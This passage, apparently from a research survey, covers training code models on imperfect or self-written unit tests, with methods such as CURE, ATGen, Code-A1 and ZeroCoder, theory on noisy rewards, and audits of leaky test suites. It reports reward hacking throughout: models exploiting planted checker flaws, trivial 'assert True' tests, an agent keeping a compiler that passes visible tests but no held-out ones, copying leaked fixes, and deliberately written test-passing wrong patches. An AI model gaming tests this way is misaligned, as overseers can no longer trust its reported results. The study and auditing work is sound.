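Without training, the model's tests were poor enough to lower accuracy. Lin and colleagues had the original model write several programs for each MBPP problem and used its own tests to pick the best one. Accuracy was 35.00%, compared with 38.60% when the model wrote just one program. The tests may not account for the whole drop, because the single program used the most likely token at every step, while the candidates were random samples. Accuracy fell even though the model produced the tests using step-by-step reasoning and voting, which had raised the share of fully correct test suites from 18.6% to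 31.4%.

Accepting more of the data did not solve the problem either. The loosest filter doubled the data but left the MBPP score at 36.00%. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained with that filter scored 22.41%, which was better than the untrained model but well below the 25.97% achieved with the strict filter.

### When code and tests agree on the wrong answer

Agreement between a program and its tests is good evidence that both are correct only if wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests. Suppose 40% of a model's programs and 30% of its test suites are correct, and a correct suite accepts 10% of wrong programs. In 1,000 random pairings of a program and a suite, both are correct in 120, and a correct suite accepts a wrong program in another 18. Both are wrong in 420. If they agree by chance in 2% of those 420, this adds about 8 bad pairs, and 82% of the agreeing pairs are fully correct. If they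 agree in 30% because the model misreads problems in the same way each time, this adds 126 bad pairs instead, and only 45% of the agreeing pairs are fully correct.

One of the Sol-Ver problems asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, returned as text in a particular format. The tests from the first round expected a bare number, such as 5 for the inputs 20 and 25. A program that also ignored the format would have passed all of them, and Sol-Ver would have trained the model on both the program and the tests. By the third round, the model was writing tests that expected text beginning with "GCD", so later rounds can correct such misreadings, though the procedure doesn't guarantee that they will.

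Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for when bad tests are still useful. Suppose someone chooses between a correct and a wrong program by counting how many tests each passes. Let t be the chance that a test is correct, a the chance that the wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong test. The correct program passes every correct test and, by assumption, no wrong ones. Its average lead per test is therefore

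μ = t(1 − a) − (1 − t)b

If μ is positive, enough tests will almost certainly select the correct program, but if μ is negative, adding tests makes a wrong choice more likely.

The correct program can come out ahead even when most of the tests are wrong. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, it does so as long as more than 14% of tests are correct. But a shared misreading raises b, and if b rises to 0.5, more than 45% of tests must be correct.

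The result also assumes that each test is an independent draw. A model that misunderstands a problem may make the same mistake in all of its tests, which would make 100 tests hardly better evidence than one. The proof's guarantee is also weak for small suites. With 16 tests and a lead of 0.5 per test, the guaranteed chance of ranking the two programs correctly is only about 39%, though the real chance should be much higher.

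The opposite danger is that tests become too easy. If a tester is rewarded whenever a program passes, `assert True` always earns the reward, even though it catches no bugs. Training a single model to write both code and tests adds to the incentive for weak tests, because they make its code look better. Wang, Yan and colleagues call this *self-collusion*, and consider it a particular risk when the model can see the program it is testing. They didn't measure it in a single model that could see the code it was testing, so it remains a plausible worry.

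### CURE and ATGen

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained one model to write both programs and tests, using a system called CURE. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. A set of true tests, which came with the problem, determines which programs are correct. A generated test is then scored as follows:

- If it accepts every correct program, it earns one point for each wrong program it rejects.
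- If it rejects any correct program, it loses one point for each wrong program it accepts.

In the longest-string example, suppose the programs are A and C, which are correct, and B and `return max(strings, key=len)`, which are wrong. The last of these crashes on an empty list. The generated tests would get these scores:

| Test | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
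| Empty list gives None | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | +1 |
| "zoo", "apple" gives "apple" | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | +1 |
| `assert True` | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| "dog", "cat" gives "dog" | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | −2 |

A simpler reward gives a test one point for accepting all correct programs, so `assert True` scores as highly as a useful test. When the researchers tried that reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the wrong ones. With CURE's reward, these figures were 36.5% and 9.1%.

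On average across two Qwen2.5 models and five benchmarks, CURE raised the accuracy of generated tests by 37.8 percentage points and the accuracy of single programs by 5.3. It also raised accuracy by 9.0 points when the model used its own tests to choose the best of 16 programs.

CURE needs no trusted solutions, but it does need true tests for every training problem. The reward for code also comes entirely from those true tests, so during this training the model's own tests never decide whether its code is good. (The problems come from CodeContests, so some of the "true" tests may be faulty too.)

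The team then used a trained 4-billion-parameter CURE model to write tests for training a 14-billion-parameter model. After 150 steps, the gains were comparable to those from training with the true tests. Because the tester had already learned from true tests, this is evidence that a well-trained tester can be reused on problems without tests, but not that a model can do without true tests from the start.

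*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate tester on increasingly difficult bugs. The tester sees a problem and a faulty program, and writes a test. It gets one reward if the test's expected output matches that of a trusted solution, and another if the faulty program then fails the test. When the tester succeeds, another model writes new solutions until one passes the latest test but fails the human-written tests. That program has a bug the tester missed, so the tester is given it next.

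With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of tests with correct outputs rose from 26.6% to 74.4%, and the share that also exposed the bug rose from 14.4% to 37.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed collection of faulty programs produced most of these gains, reaching 71.6% and 34.0%. Supplying harder bugs added about three points to each.

In one version, the researchers rewarded the model for any input that would expose the bug if someone supplied the right output. The share of such inputs rose to 62.6%, from about 47% with the ordinary reward, but the model predicted the right output for only 44.7% of them, down from 65.6%. The share of usable tests stayed at about 30%. The right output is often hardest to work out for inputs that break programs. When a trusted solution is available, it therefore makes sense for the model to propose inputs and the solution to supply the outputs.

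Li, Dai and colleagues also used the tests to choose among several programs for each problem in APPS, a large collection of programming problems. With ten tests, the chosen program was correct 35.00% of the time, compared with 30.67% using tests from an earlier trained test generator and 38.33% using human tests. The generated tests thus missed some mistakes that the human tests caught.

### Code-A1

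Code-A1 also uses separate models for code and tests, but trains both. The coder's reward rises when its programs pass more tests, and the tester's rises when they fail. Since the tester isn't rewarded for helping the coder pass, Code-A1 lets it read the program and target specific weaknesses.

A tester rewarded only for making programs fail could write tests that are impossible to pass. Code-A1 therefore runs each test on a trusted solution. It discards duplicates and inputs that cause errors, and replaces wrong expected outputs with the trusted solution's. Half of the tester's reward is for valid tests and half is for difficult ones. Rewarding only validity made the tester converge on trivial tests, while rewarding only difficulty made training unstable, and the tester found hard cases mostly by luck.

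The system also saves tests that programs have failed and keeps using them until the coder passes them reliably. Without the saved tests, the average score of the smallest coder fell from 56.95% to 55.78%. When the tester wasn't given the program, the score fell to 55.00%.

In one example, a problem asked for all distinct sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The coder's program passed all eight tests supplied with the problem, but it could return the same set twice. After training, the tester wrote a test that exposes this bug. Its input is the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 with a target of 0, for which the program would return the set −2, 1, 1 twice.

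The researchers trained code models of three sizes on 9,688 hard problems and compared Code-A1 with two alternatives. One used the supplied tests, and the other had a single model write tests without seeing the code. The table shows the average score on three code benchmarks.

| Coder | Untrained | Supplied tests | One model for both tasks | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
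| 3B | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7B | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

Code-A1 came first at every size, but it beat the supplied tests by at most one point. The paper calls those tests human-annotated, which may be wrong. The problems come from the KodCode dataset, and RobustTests describes KodCode as generating problems, tests and solutions together. If the supplied tests also come from KodCode, Code-A1 has matched another model's tests, and how it compares with human-written tests is unknown.

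The single model did almost as well as the separate ones, which suggests that competition between models matters less than reliable expected outputs. In both set-ups, a trusted solution checked and corrected the tests. This removes most shared misreadings, because a test that repeats the coder's mistake has its expected output corrected before it affects any reward.

### ZeroCoder

In *ZeroCoder*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to do without any true labels. One model writes eight programs and eight tests for each problem, and the system runs every program on every test to produce a table of passes and failures. A selection rule then picks the programs most likely to be correct. The simplest rule chooses those that pass the most tests, while another looks for large groups of programs that pass and fail the same tests. Selected programs earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

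ZeroCoder rewards a test for accepting one of the selected programs. To discourage tests like `assert True`, it also makes small changes to that program, such as replacing `>=` with `<`, and gives the test more reward the more of these altered versions it rejects. The weight on this second reward increases during training, so the model first learns to write valid tests and then demanding ones. In a version of ZeroCoder that also used ten labelled problems, removing the second reward cut the average code score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 42.2% to 35.3%, compared with 34.7% for the untrained model.

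This reward solves the problem of trivial tests but not of shared misreadings. Suppose ZeroCoder selects program B, which returns the alphabetically last string. B passes a test that expects "zoo" when given "zoo" and "apple", and the test would catch many changes to B, so it earns a high reward. As the tester gets better at describing B's behaviour, its tests will reject programs A and C more reliably.

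ZeroCoder also drops problems whose table of results is too uniform to be useful, which removed about three quarters of the 5,000 training problems. The table below shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average code score with different sources of reward.

| Source of the reward | Average code score |
|---|---|
| No training | 34.7% |
| Own tests, written once before training | 31.1% |
| Own tests, written during training by an untrained tester | 32.9% |
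| ZeroCoder without labels, depending on the selection rule | 35.1% to 39.8% |
| ZeroCoder with ten labelled problems | 42.2% |
| True solutions and tests for every problem | 43.2% |

Training on the model's own tests without improving the tester made the code worse, and it slightly lowered the average score for the two other models in the study. Sol-Ver improved with self-written tests, but it also trained the tester, voted on outputs and ignored problems where no program agreed with the tests.

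The 39.8% slightly overstates the result to expect without labels. Someone with no true tests would not know which selection rule to choose, and the same rule with a slightly different setting reached only 36.3%. A rule that works at first can also get worse as the model changes, which Fan and colleagues call *selector drift*. In their runs, the share of selected programs that were wrong fluctuated and sometimes rose.

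The ten labelled problems mainly serve to correct this. Before each training step, the system tries 80 settings of the selection rule on them and keeps the one that most often picks a correct program. On all three models, this method worked better than using the same ten problems only as extra training data. A person can check ten problems by hand, so this is probably the study's most practical result.

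The exact scores are less certain. With one selection rule, adding the ten problems as training data lowered the score from 39.8% to 37.1%. It's hard to see why ten correct labels would make a model worse, so scores probably vary by a few points from run to run by chance. The one-point gap between ten labels and full supervision could easily be larger or smaller in another run.

Writing tests automatically also takes time. About 83% of ZeroCoder's training time went to running programs and their altered versions, and only 9% to updating the model.

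| Method | What the tester is rewarded for | True labels still needed | Comparison with trusted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Accepting correct programs and rejecting wrong ones | True tests for every training problem | Comparable, when a finished tester trained another model |
| ATGen | Correct outputs that expose a known bug | A trusted solution and human tests for every problem | 35.0% against 38.3% when choosing among programs |
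| Code-A1 | Valid tests that the current program fails | A trusted solution for every problem | 0.4 to 1.0 points higher, but those tests may not be human |
| ZeroCoder | Agreeing with selected programs and rejecting altered ones | None, or ten labelled problems | 3.4 points lower at best without labels, 1.0 lower with ten |

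## What wrong tests do over many rounds

Wrong test results do the most harm in repeated training when they recur. Suppose 40% of a model's programs for some problem are correct, 6% are wrong but always pass, and 54% are wrong and always fail. Keeping only the programs that pass gives training data that is 87% correct (40 out of 46). If the next model copies those proportions, all its programs will pass, so filtering removes nothing and accuracy stays at 87% in every later round.

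Suppose instead that any wrong program has a 10% chance of passing, independently on each attempt. The first round gives the same result, because 10% of the 60 wrong programs is again 6. But the second round catches 90% of the wrong programs that passed the first, which raises accuracy to 98.5%, and the third round raises it to 99.9%.

Both suites start with a false positive rate of 10%. The rate stays there if the errors are random, but rises to 100% after one round if they are persistent, because the only wrong programs left are the ones the suite can't catch. Flaky tests, time limits on a busy machine and AI judges can produce random errors. But an ordinary unit test gives the same result whenever it runs the same program, so most of a test suite's errors are persistent.

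The example assumes that correct programs always pass, that each model copies its training data exactly, and that no new bugs appear. It also ignores the effect of training on other problems. A real model might do better than 87% if that training discourages the same bug, or worse if it rewards the bug.

### The index J

Rewards with random errors are easier to analyse. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out their effect on GRPO and found that the direction of learning depends on a single number, Youden's index:

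J = true positive rate − false positive rate

These are s and f in the filtering formula, the shares of correct and wrong programs that pass. J is 1 for a perfect suite and 0 for a suite whose results are unrelated to correctness. It is negative if wrong programs pass more often than correct ones.

Correct programs earn an average reward of s and wrong ones earn f, so the difference is J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, which makes the average difference in advantage J/σ. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct program and one kind of wrong program, the wrong share p changes at the rate

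dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive. If J is above zero, p therefore falls towards 0, and if J is below zero, p rises towards 1. Noise that leaves J positive changes how long training takes but not where it ends up.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 steps and flipped the test results at random. The model's pass@1 on other problems was 12.8% before training. The table shows the average of five runs for each setting.

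| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The threshold matches the theoretical prediction. The claim that noise only slows training is less certain, because training stopped before the noisy runs could catch up with the clean one. The two settings with J = 0.3 also ended at different scores, though the formula may explain this. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, few attempts earn a reward under the false negatives, which makes σ much smaller and J/σ about 2.3 times larger than under the false positives.

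In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found a similar threshold for filtered synthetic data. They argue that selecting good outputs can prevent collapse even if the checker is imperfect. Their theory covers a classifier trained on randomly mislabelled examples. The classifier switches sharply from complete failure to perfect accuracy, depending on how often the checker accepts correct and incorrect labels.

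A suite's starting J can be very misleading when its errors are persistent. The suite in the 87% example starts with J = 0.9, which would lead to perfect accuracy if errors were random. The bad suite for the longest-string problem has s = 2/3 and f = 3/4, so J is about −0.08. With random errors at those rates, accuracy would fall from 60% to 57%, then 54%, and eventually to zero. With the suite's actual errors, it falls to 57% and stays there. Rad and colleagues allow J to change during training. In both examples, J reaches zero after one round and learning stops, which nobody could have predicted from the starting value.

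### Correcting for known error rates

If test errors are random and their rates are known, the reward can be adjusted to cancel them on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give two ways to do this. The *backward correction* replaces each reward R of 0 or 1 with

(R − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

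The denominator is J. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, the reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a failure. A correct program then receives an average reward of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1, and a wrong program receives an average of 0, the same as with perfect tests. When J is close to zero, dividing by it makes the rewards very noisy.

The *forward correction* requires only the false negative rate. If that rate is 20%, passes get a weight of 0.2 and failures get −0.8. Correct programs then have a weight of zero on average, while wrong programs have a negative weight, which makes the model less likely to generate them.

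Neither correction works when applied to the rewards before GRPO scales them within each group, because the scaling undoes the change. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after the scaling.

They tested the forward correction on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker, which often rejects correct answers written in an unexpected format. A small language model rechecked a sample of the rejected answers to estimate the checker's false negative rate. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on six test sets was 41.1% with the plain checker and 43.1% with the correction. It was 39.3% when the rechecks were used only to overturn individual rejections.

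In a harder test, the false positive rate was 20% and the false negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, so J was positive for every format. Yet without a correction, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, which the threshold theory wouldn't predict. With the two corrections, accuracy rose to 31.2% and 31.9%.

These errors depended on the format, but they weren't persistent like a bug. A hash of the answer's text decided whether to flip each result, so changing one word could change the verdict, and a model can't learn to exploit a hash. Corrections can't fix persistent errors. In the longest-string example, programs A and B both pass every time, so any formula that uses only the test result and average error rates will give them the same reward.

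### Learning the checker's mistakes

Yi and colleagues studied a checker with a consistent bias, using linear regression. The true weights are θ*, but the checker's own idea of them is θc. In each round, the current model generates labels, the checker accepts those close enough to its own predictions, and the next model fits the accepted data. They prove that the expected squared distance between the model and θc after k rounds is at most

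ρ^(2k) × the squared distance at the start + sampling error

where ρ is less than 1. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the sampling error disappears and the model converges to θc. A stricter checker speeds this up but doesn't change the destination.

Suppose the true value of a single weight is 0, the checker's value is 1, and the model starts at −2. If each round halves the distance to the checker's value, the model moves to −0.5, 0.25, 0.63 and 0.81. Its error shrinks from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then grows towards 1. Someone who stopped after two rounds would reasonably conclude that the method worked and might run more rounds.

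Yi and colleagues also tried this on an image model that had learned to draw handwritten digits from 500 real examples. In each of 40 rounds, a checker trained on 60,000 real images kept the most realistic-looking 10% of the model's drawings of each digit, and the model retrained on those. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, it reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker checkers, quality levelled off early or got worse.

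The checker in the theorem favours labels near one particular answer, whereas a test suite accepts many different programs and rewards them all equally. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that a code model will end up writing programs that pass, but doesn't show whether they will be correct.

Stricter checks can also increase a model's error, even when the checks make no mistakes. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study regression with a checker that knows the true answer and accepts anything within a chosen distance of it. When only some of the model's weights are updated, tightening the threshold first lowers the error and then raises it, because too few examples pass. They also find that some randomness in the generated answers helps. With too little, the checker mostly accepts examples that the model already fits well, so the model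 learns little from them. For code, this is an argument for sampling at a fairly high temperature when the tests are strict.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues, whose "python" experiment came up earlier, planted several kinds of error in a perfect checker to compare their effects. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO for up to 500 steps. At each step, the model made four attempts at each of 64 new problems. The researchers still had the perfect checker, so they could track true accuracy throughout.

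The table shows pass@1 on 500 new problems after training.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21% | 16% | |
| No errors | 86% | 94% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82% | 87% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84% | 80% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85% | 93% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69% | 54% | Plateau |
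| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64% | 54% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 1% | 2% | Collapse |

In a *delay*, accuracy rises more slowly but eventually gets close to that of clean training, although the OLMo run that randomly lost half its correct answers was still well short when training ended. In a *plateau*, accuracy rises and then levels off too low. With the 10% tolerance, the false positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the full reward, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from.

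Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Rewarding "Certainly" and rewarding "python" had different effects because of what the models wrote along with each word. The models could put "Certainly!" in front of an otherwise normal solution, but rewarding "python" also rewarded code with made-up output, which almost always gave a wrong answer.

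Egashira and colleagues measured this with the *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage of answers containing a phrase, calculated from the true results. It is positive if answers with the phrase tend to be better than other answers to the same problem. They trained a separate OLMo model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, accepting any answer that contained that model's phrase.

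| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases have nearly the same conditional advantage, but one was about twice as common at the start. The model trained with "let me verify" solved problems without using the phrase, while the one trained with "reason step by" just repeated its instructions. Apparently, a fairly small difference in how often a bad habit appears can determine whether training amplifies or removes it.

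The average error rate did not predict these results. Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers did little damage, while the "python" rule destroyed the model even though it accepted few wrong answers at first. In another comparison, the researchers halved the range of accepted wrong answers by allowing errors only above the true value, or only below it. This lowered the starting false positive rate but made the final result worse, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

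The error also had to be consistent to do the most harm. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally. This fits the contrast between random and persistent errors.

Occasional accurate rewards also helped. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten largely fixed the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

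The main results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the outcome depended on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that ruined the other models had no effect on it. The experiments therefore show that persistent errors can ruin a model, but not how often errors in real test suites do so.

### A weak suite that people actually use

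Zhang tested the effect of real errors by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with two sets of tests. One version used MBPP's few original tests as the reward, and the other used the much larger set of extra tests in MBPP+. Both used GRPO on the same 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds each. Zhang fixed the design in advance, including a rule that a difference of 1.5 percentage points or more would count as harm.

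The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On 292 other problems, scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained on the weak tests. The upper limit of the estimate was 0.75 points, well within the margin. False positives stayed at around 15% of rewarded attempts throughout.

Zhang examined all 2,821 of these false positives and confirmed that about 48% were wrong programs. In the other cases, either the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem doesn't allow, required an unstated convention or ran into a time limit, or the cause remained unclear. An earlier version of the audit put the share of wrong programs at 69%, but it fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests.

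Training seems to have preserved bugs the model already had, without teaching it new ones. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models and found the same characteristic wrong outputs for most of the errors that persisted in training. For the most common persistent error, all 55 confirmed examples were different programs, so the model hadn't settled on one trick. Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, also showed no growth in false positives, even when Zhang ran new training for 800 steps.

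The result is good evidence that these weak tests did little harm in this set-up, but the models didn't learn much. Accuracy on the other problems rose by less than 3 points with either suite, so a loss of only 0.75 points could be about a third of the total gain.

Zhang and colleagues (a different Zhang), who audited SWE-Gym's bug-fixing tasks, also found no clear benefit from catching false positives, which are wrong patches that pass the tests. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 512 audited tasks, with and without new tests aimed at these patches. The new tests lowered the training reward on the affected tasks by 13 points, but scores on other tasks didn't change detectably. The experiment wasn't very strong, since the new tests caught only about a quarter of the known false positives.

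Removing false negatives did help. Models trained on audited tasks, without the new tests, scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. Each comparison used three seeds, the same number of tasks and a matching mix of difficulty.

Dropping the tasks that the model never solves was no substitute. Of those tasks, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. But with GRPO, the model learns nothing from a task it always fails, so removing that task changes little. This filter also keeps the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves, which are more likely to do harm.

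False negatives only delayed learning in the arithmetic experiments, where the model could avoid them all by changing one habit, such as its answer format. But in SWE-Gym, one task might require a particular private method and another an exact error message, and learning one of these details doesn't help with the next.

### Why persistent errors can be disastrous or nearly harmless

Because of the planted errors, writing "python" earned the reward on every arithmetic problem, so each success made the models more likely to write it on the others. A wrong MBPP program usually passes only the tests for its own problem, so rewarding it affects other problems much less, unless many test suites miss the same kind of bug.

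Wrong programs that pass weak tests are also often near misses. They are more like the arithmetic answers within 10% of the right value than the invented "python" outputs, so a plateau would be more likely than a collapse. A plateau is hard to detect unless training with accurate tests can raise the model's performance above it. Clean training raised arithmetic accuracy by 65 points for Qwen and 77 for OLMo, so there was a large gain for bad rewards to reduce. In Zhang's experiment, even the stricter tests added less than 3 points.

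Zhang's set-up also does little to favour wrong programs over correct ones. If both pass, GRPO gives them the same advantage. Training reinforces a wrong program most when no correct program in the group passes, which happened in about 12% of the groups with any passes. In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, the rewarded habit was much easier than the task, so it became dominant before the models could learn the arithmetic.

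The two results are therefore compatible. They suggest that a weak test suite is fairly safe for a short run in which each gap affects one problem, but dangerous if the model can exploit gaps in many problems with a single easy behaviour. A longer run with larger gains could still reach a ceiling, as in the 87% example, though neither study tested that for code.

### An audit before training

Zhang could predict where false positives would occur before any training took place. The audit needs the starting model and a second, stricter test suite:

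1. Sample 16 programs for each problem from the starting model.
2. Run every program on both the reward tests and the stricter suite.
3. Take the programs that pass the reward tests and calculate what share of them fail the stricter suite. This is the problem's *leakiness*. If no program passes the reward tests, leave it blank.
4. List programs that fail the reward tests but pass the stricter suite. Zhang's leakiness score ignores them, but they may be false negatives.
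5. Read the disagreements on the leakiest problems to find out whether the program or the stricter test is wrong.
6. Repair or drop the worst problems, then score the saved programs again.

For the longest-string problem, 16 samples might consist of six copies of A, five of B, three of C and two crashes. The bad suite passes the 11 copies of A and B. The repaired suite rejects the five copies of B, so the leakiness is 5/11, or 45%. The three copies of C turn up in step 4 and lead to the bad tie test.

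In Zhang's main experiment, leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded attempts that were false positives during training. On problems with some leakiness, that share was 46%, compared with 2% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the false positives. Step 5 matters because treating every disagreement as a bug would have roughly doubled the count of wrong programs.

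A leakiness of zero doesn't prove that a suite is sound. If only four of the 16 samples pass the reward tests and none of them fails the stricter suite, the true leakiness could still be as high as 60%. Even with 14 passes, it could be as high as 23%. Programs written during training can fill some of these gaps with little extra work, and in Zhang's case they exposed 74 more leaky problems. The audit also can't find bugs that both suites miss.

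Where no stricter test suite exists, researchers can compare passing programs with a trusted solution. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for public collections of bug-fixing tasks. In one part of the audit, an AI model tried to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. A patch counted as a success only if it behaved differently from the reference fix when both were run. The check was needed because on three of the 14 tasks where Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to have succeeded, its passing patches were the correct fix.

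With the check, Claude Sonnet 4 found qualifying patches for 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub bugs. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8%, averaged over three runs. The tests were the same, so the figure depends on which model is attacking them. It also includes some harmless differences in behaviour. For Sonnet 5.5, the behaviour differed on an input described in the bug report in only 21.8% of tasks.

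Rajan also checked 873 patches that had passed their tests and gone into the training data of an open coding model. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. Comparing its verdicts with a second reviewer's gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%, but no person checked the labels.

For ordinary self-training, samples from the starting model are a better guide than an attack because they show which mistakes the model already makes. The attack shows what wrong code a model could get past the tests if it learned to exploit their gaps.

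## Choosing which checks the model cannot influence

Gaps in a test suite do more harm when the model has some way to find them and keep using them. A model can influence a check in four ways:

1. It can read the check. A model that sees the expected outputs can write a program that produces those outputs and little else.
2. It can write or alter the check. A model that writes its own tests can make them easy, and an agent with access to the test files can change what they accept.
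3. It can learn from the results. Training makes any program that passed more likely, including one that passed by mistake.
4. It can survive because of the results. People often keep the version of a model with the best score, which may just have been lucky.

While working on a problem, the model can see the text or results of *visible tests* but not of *hidden tests*. Either kind can serve as *reward tests*, whose results decide what the model trains on. A *held-out check* is a test or review whose results never affect rewards or training data.

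| Check | Can the model read it? | Can the model alter it? | Does it learn from the results? | Do the results decide which version survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | Yes | Often | Usually | Usually |
| Hidden reward tests | No | Only if they run in its workspace | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out checks | No, unless they leak | Only if they run in its workspace | No | Often |
| Review by people or users | No | No, but it can mislead them | Only if feedback becomes training data | Sometimes |

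Leaks are common when tests come from public code. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a leak in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 tasks from real software projects. The tests were hidden, but the original fixes were on the web, and one leading model copied them on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The team now also grades every submission in a fresh copy of the environment, because a few programs had passed in the agent's own workspace but failed in a clean one.

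### Why a hidden reward test still shapes the model

GRPO uses only the results of tests, not their text, so the bad suite for the longest-string problem would still reward program B and penalize program C if it were hidden from the model. The model learns which of its programs pass from the results alone, and a run like Chaudhry's supplies 19,200 of them. The arithmetic models that learned to write "python" were also trained without being shown their checker.

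Hiding the tests stops the model from copying expected outputs while it works, so training can reward a wrong program only if it passes by accident. This protects well against elaborate tricks that the model would rarely try, but it does little to keep training from rewarding the ordinary bugs the model already writes.

### How much visible tests overstate

Visible tests are useful for debugging because the model can see the input and the wrong output when one fails, whereas a hidden test usually gives only a pass or fail. But the model may stop as soon as the visible tests pass.

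*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far visible tests overstate a program's quality. It gives coding agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). Tasks average 59 visible tests, each covering a single feature, and 93 held-out tests that combine features. In the database task, for example, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification requires such combinations to work.

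Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, but their held-out scores varied widely. One database program passed all the visible tests but 35% of the held-out ones. Claude Code, one of the agents, scored on average 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on how it searched for solutions.

The gap was larger for larger programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

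In one run on the C compiler task, the agent first wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later wrote a program that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search kept the second program because it ranked candidates by their score on the visible tests. Selection alone caused this failure, since nobody had trained the model on these results.

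Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but that seems too strong a term. Suppose each of three features works in 90% of situations, independently of the others. A test of one feature would then pass 90% of the time and a test of all three 73% of the time, a gap of 17 points even if the model never exploited the tests. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most programs with large gaps had features that worked separately but not together.

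Improving the visible test suite had mixed results. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it rose by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. Longer searches didn't reliably help.

### Hidden tests that reject correct work

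When tests are hidden from the model, the problem statement must specify what they require. Audits of well-known benchmarks in 2026 found that problem statements often fail to do this.

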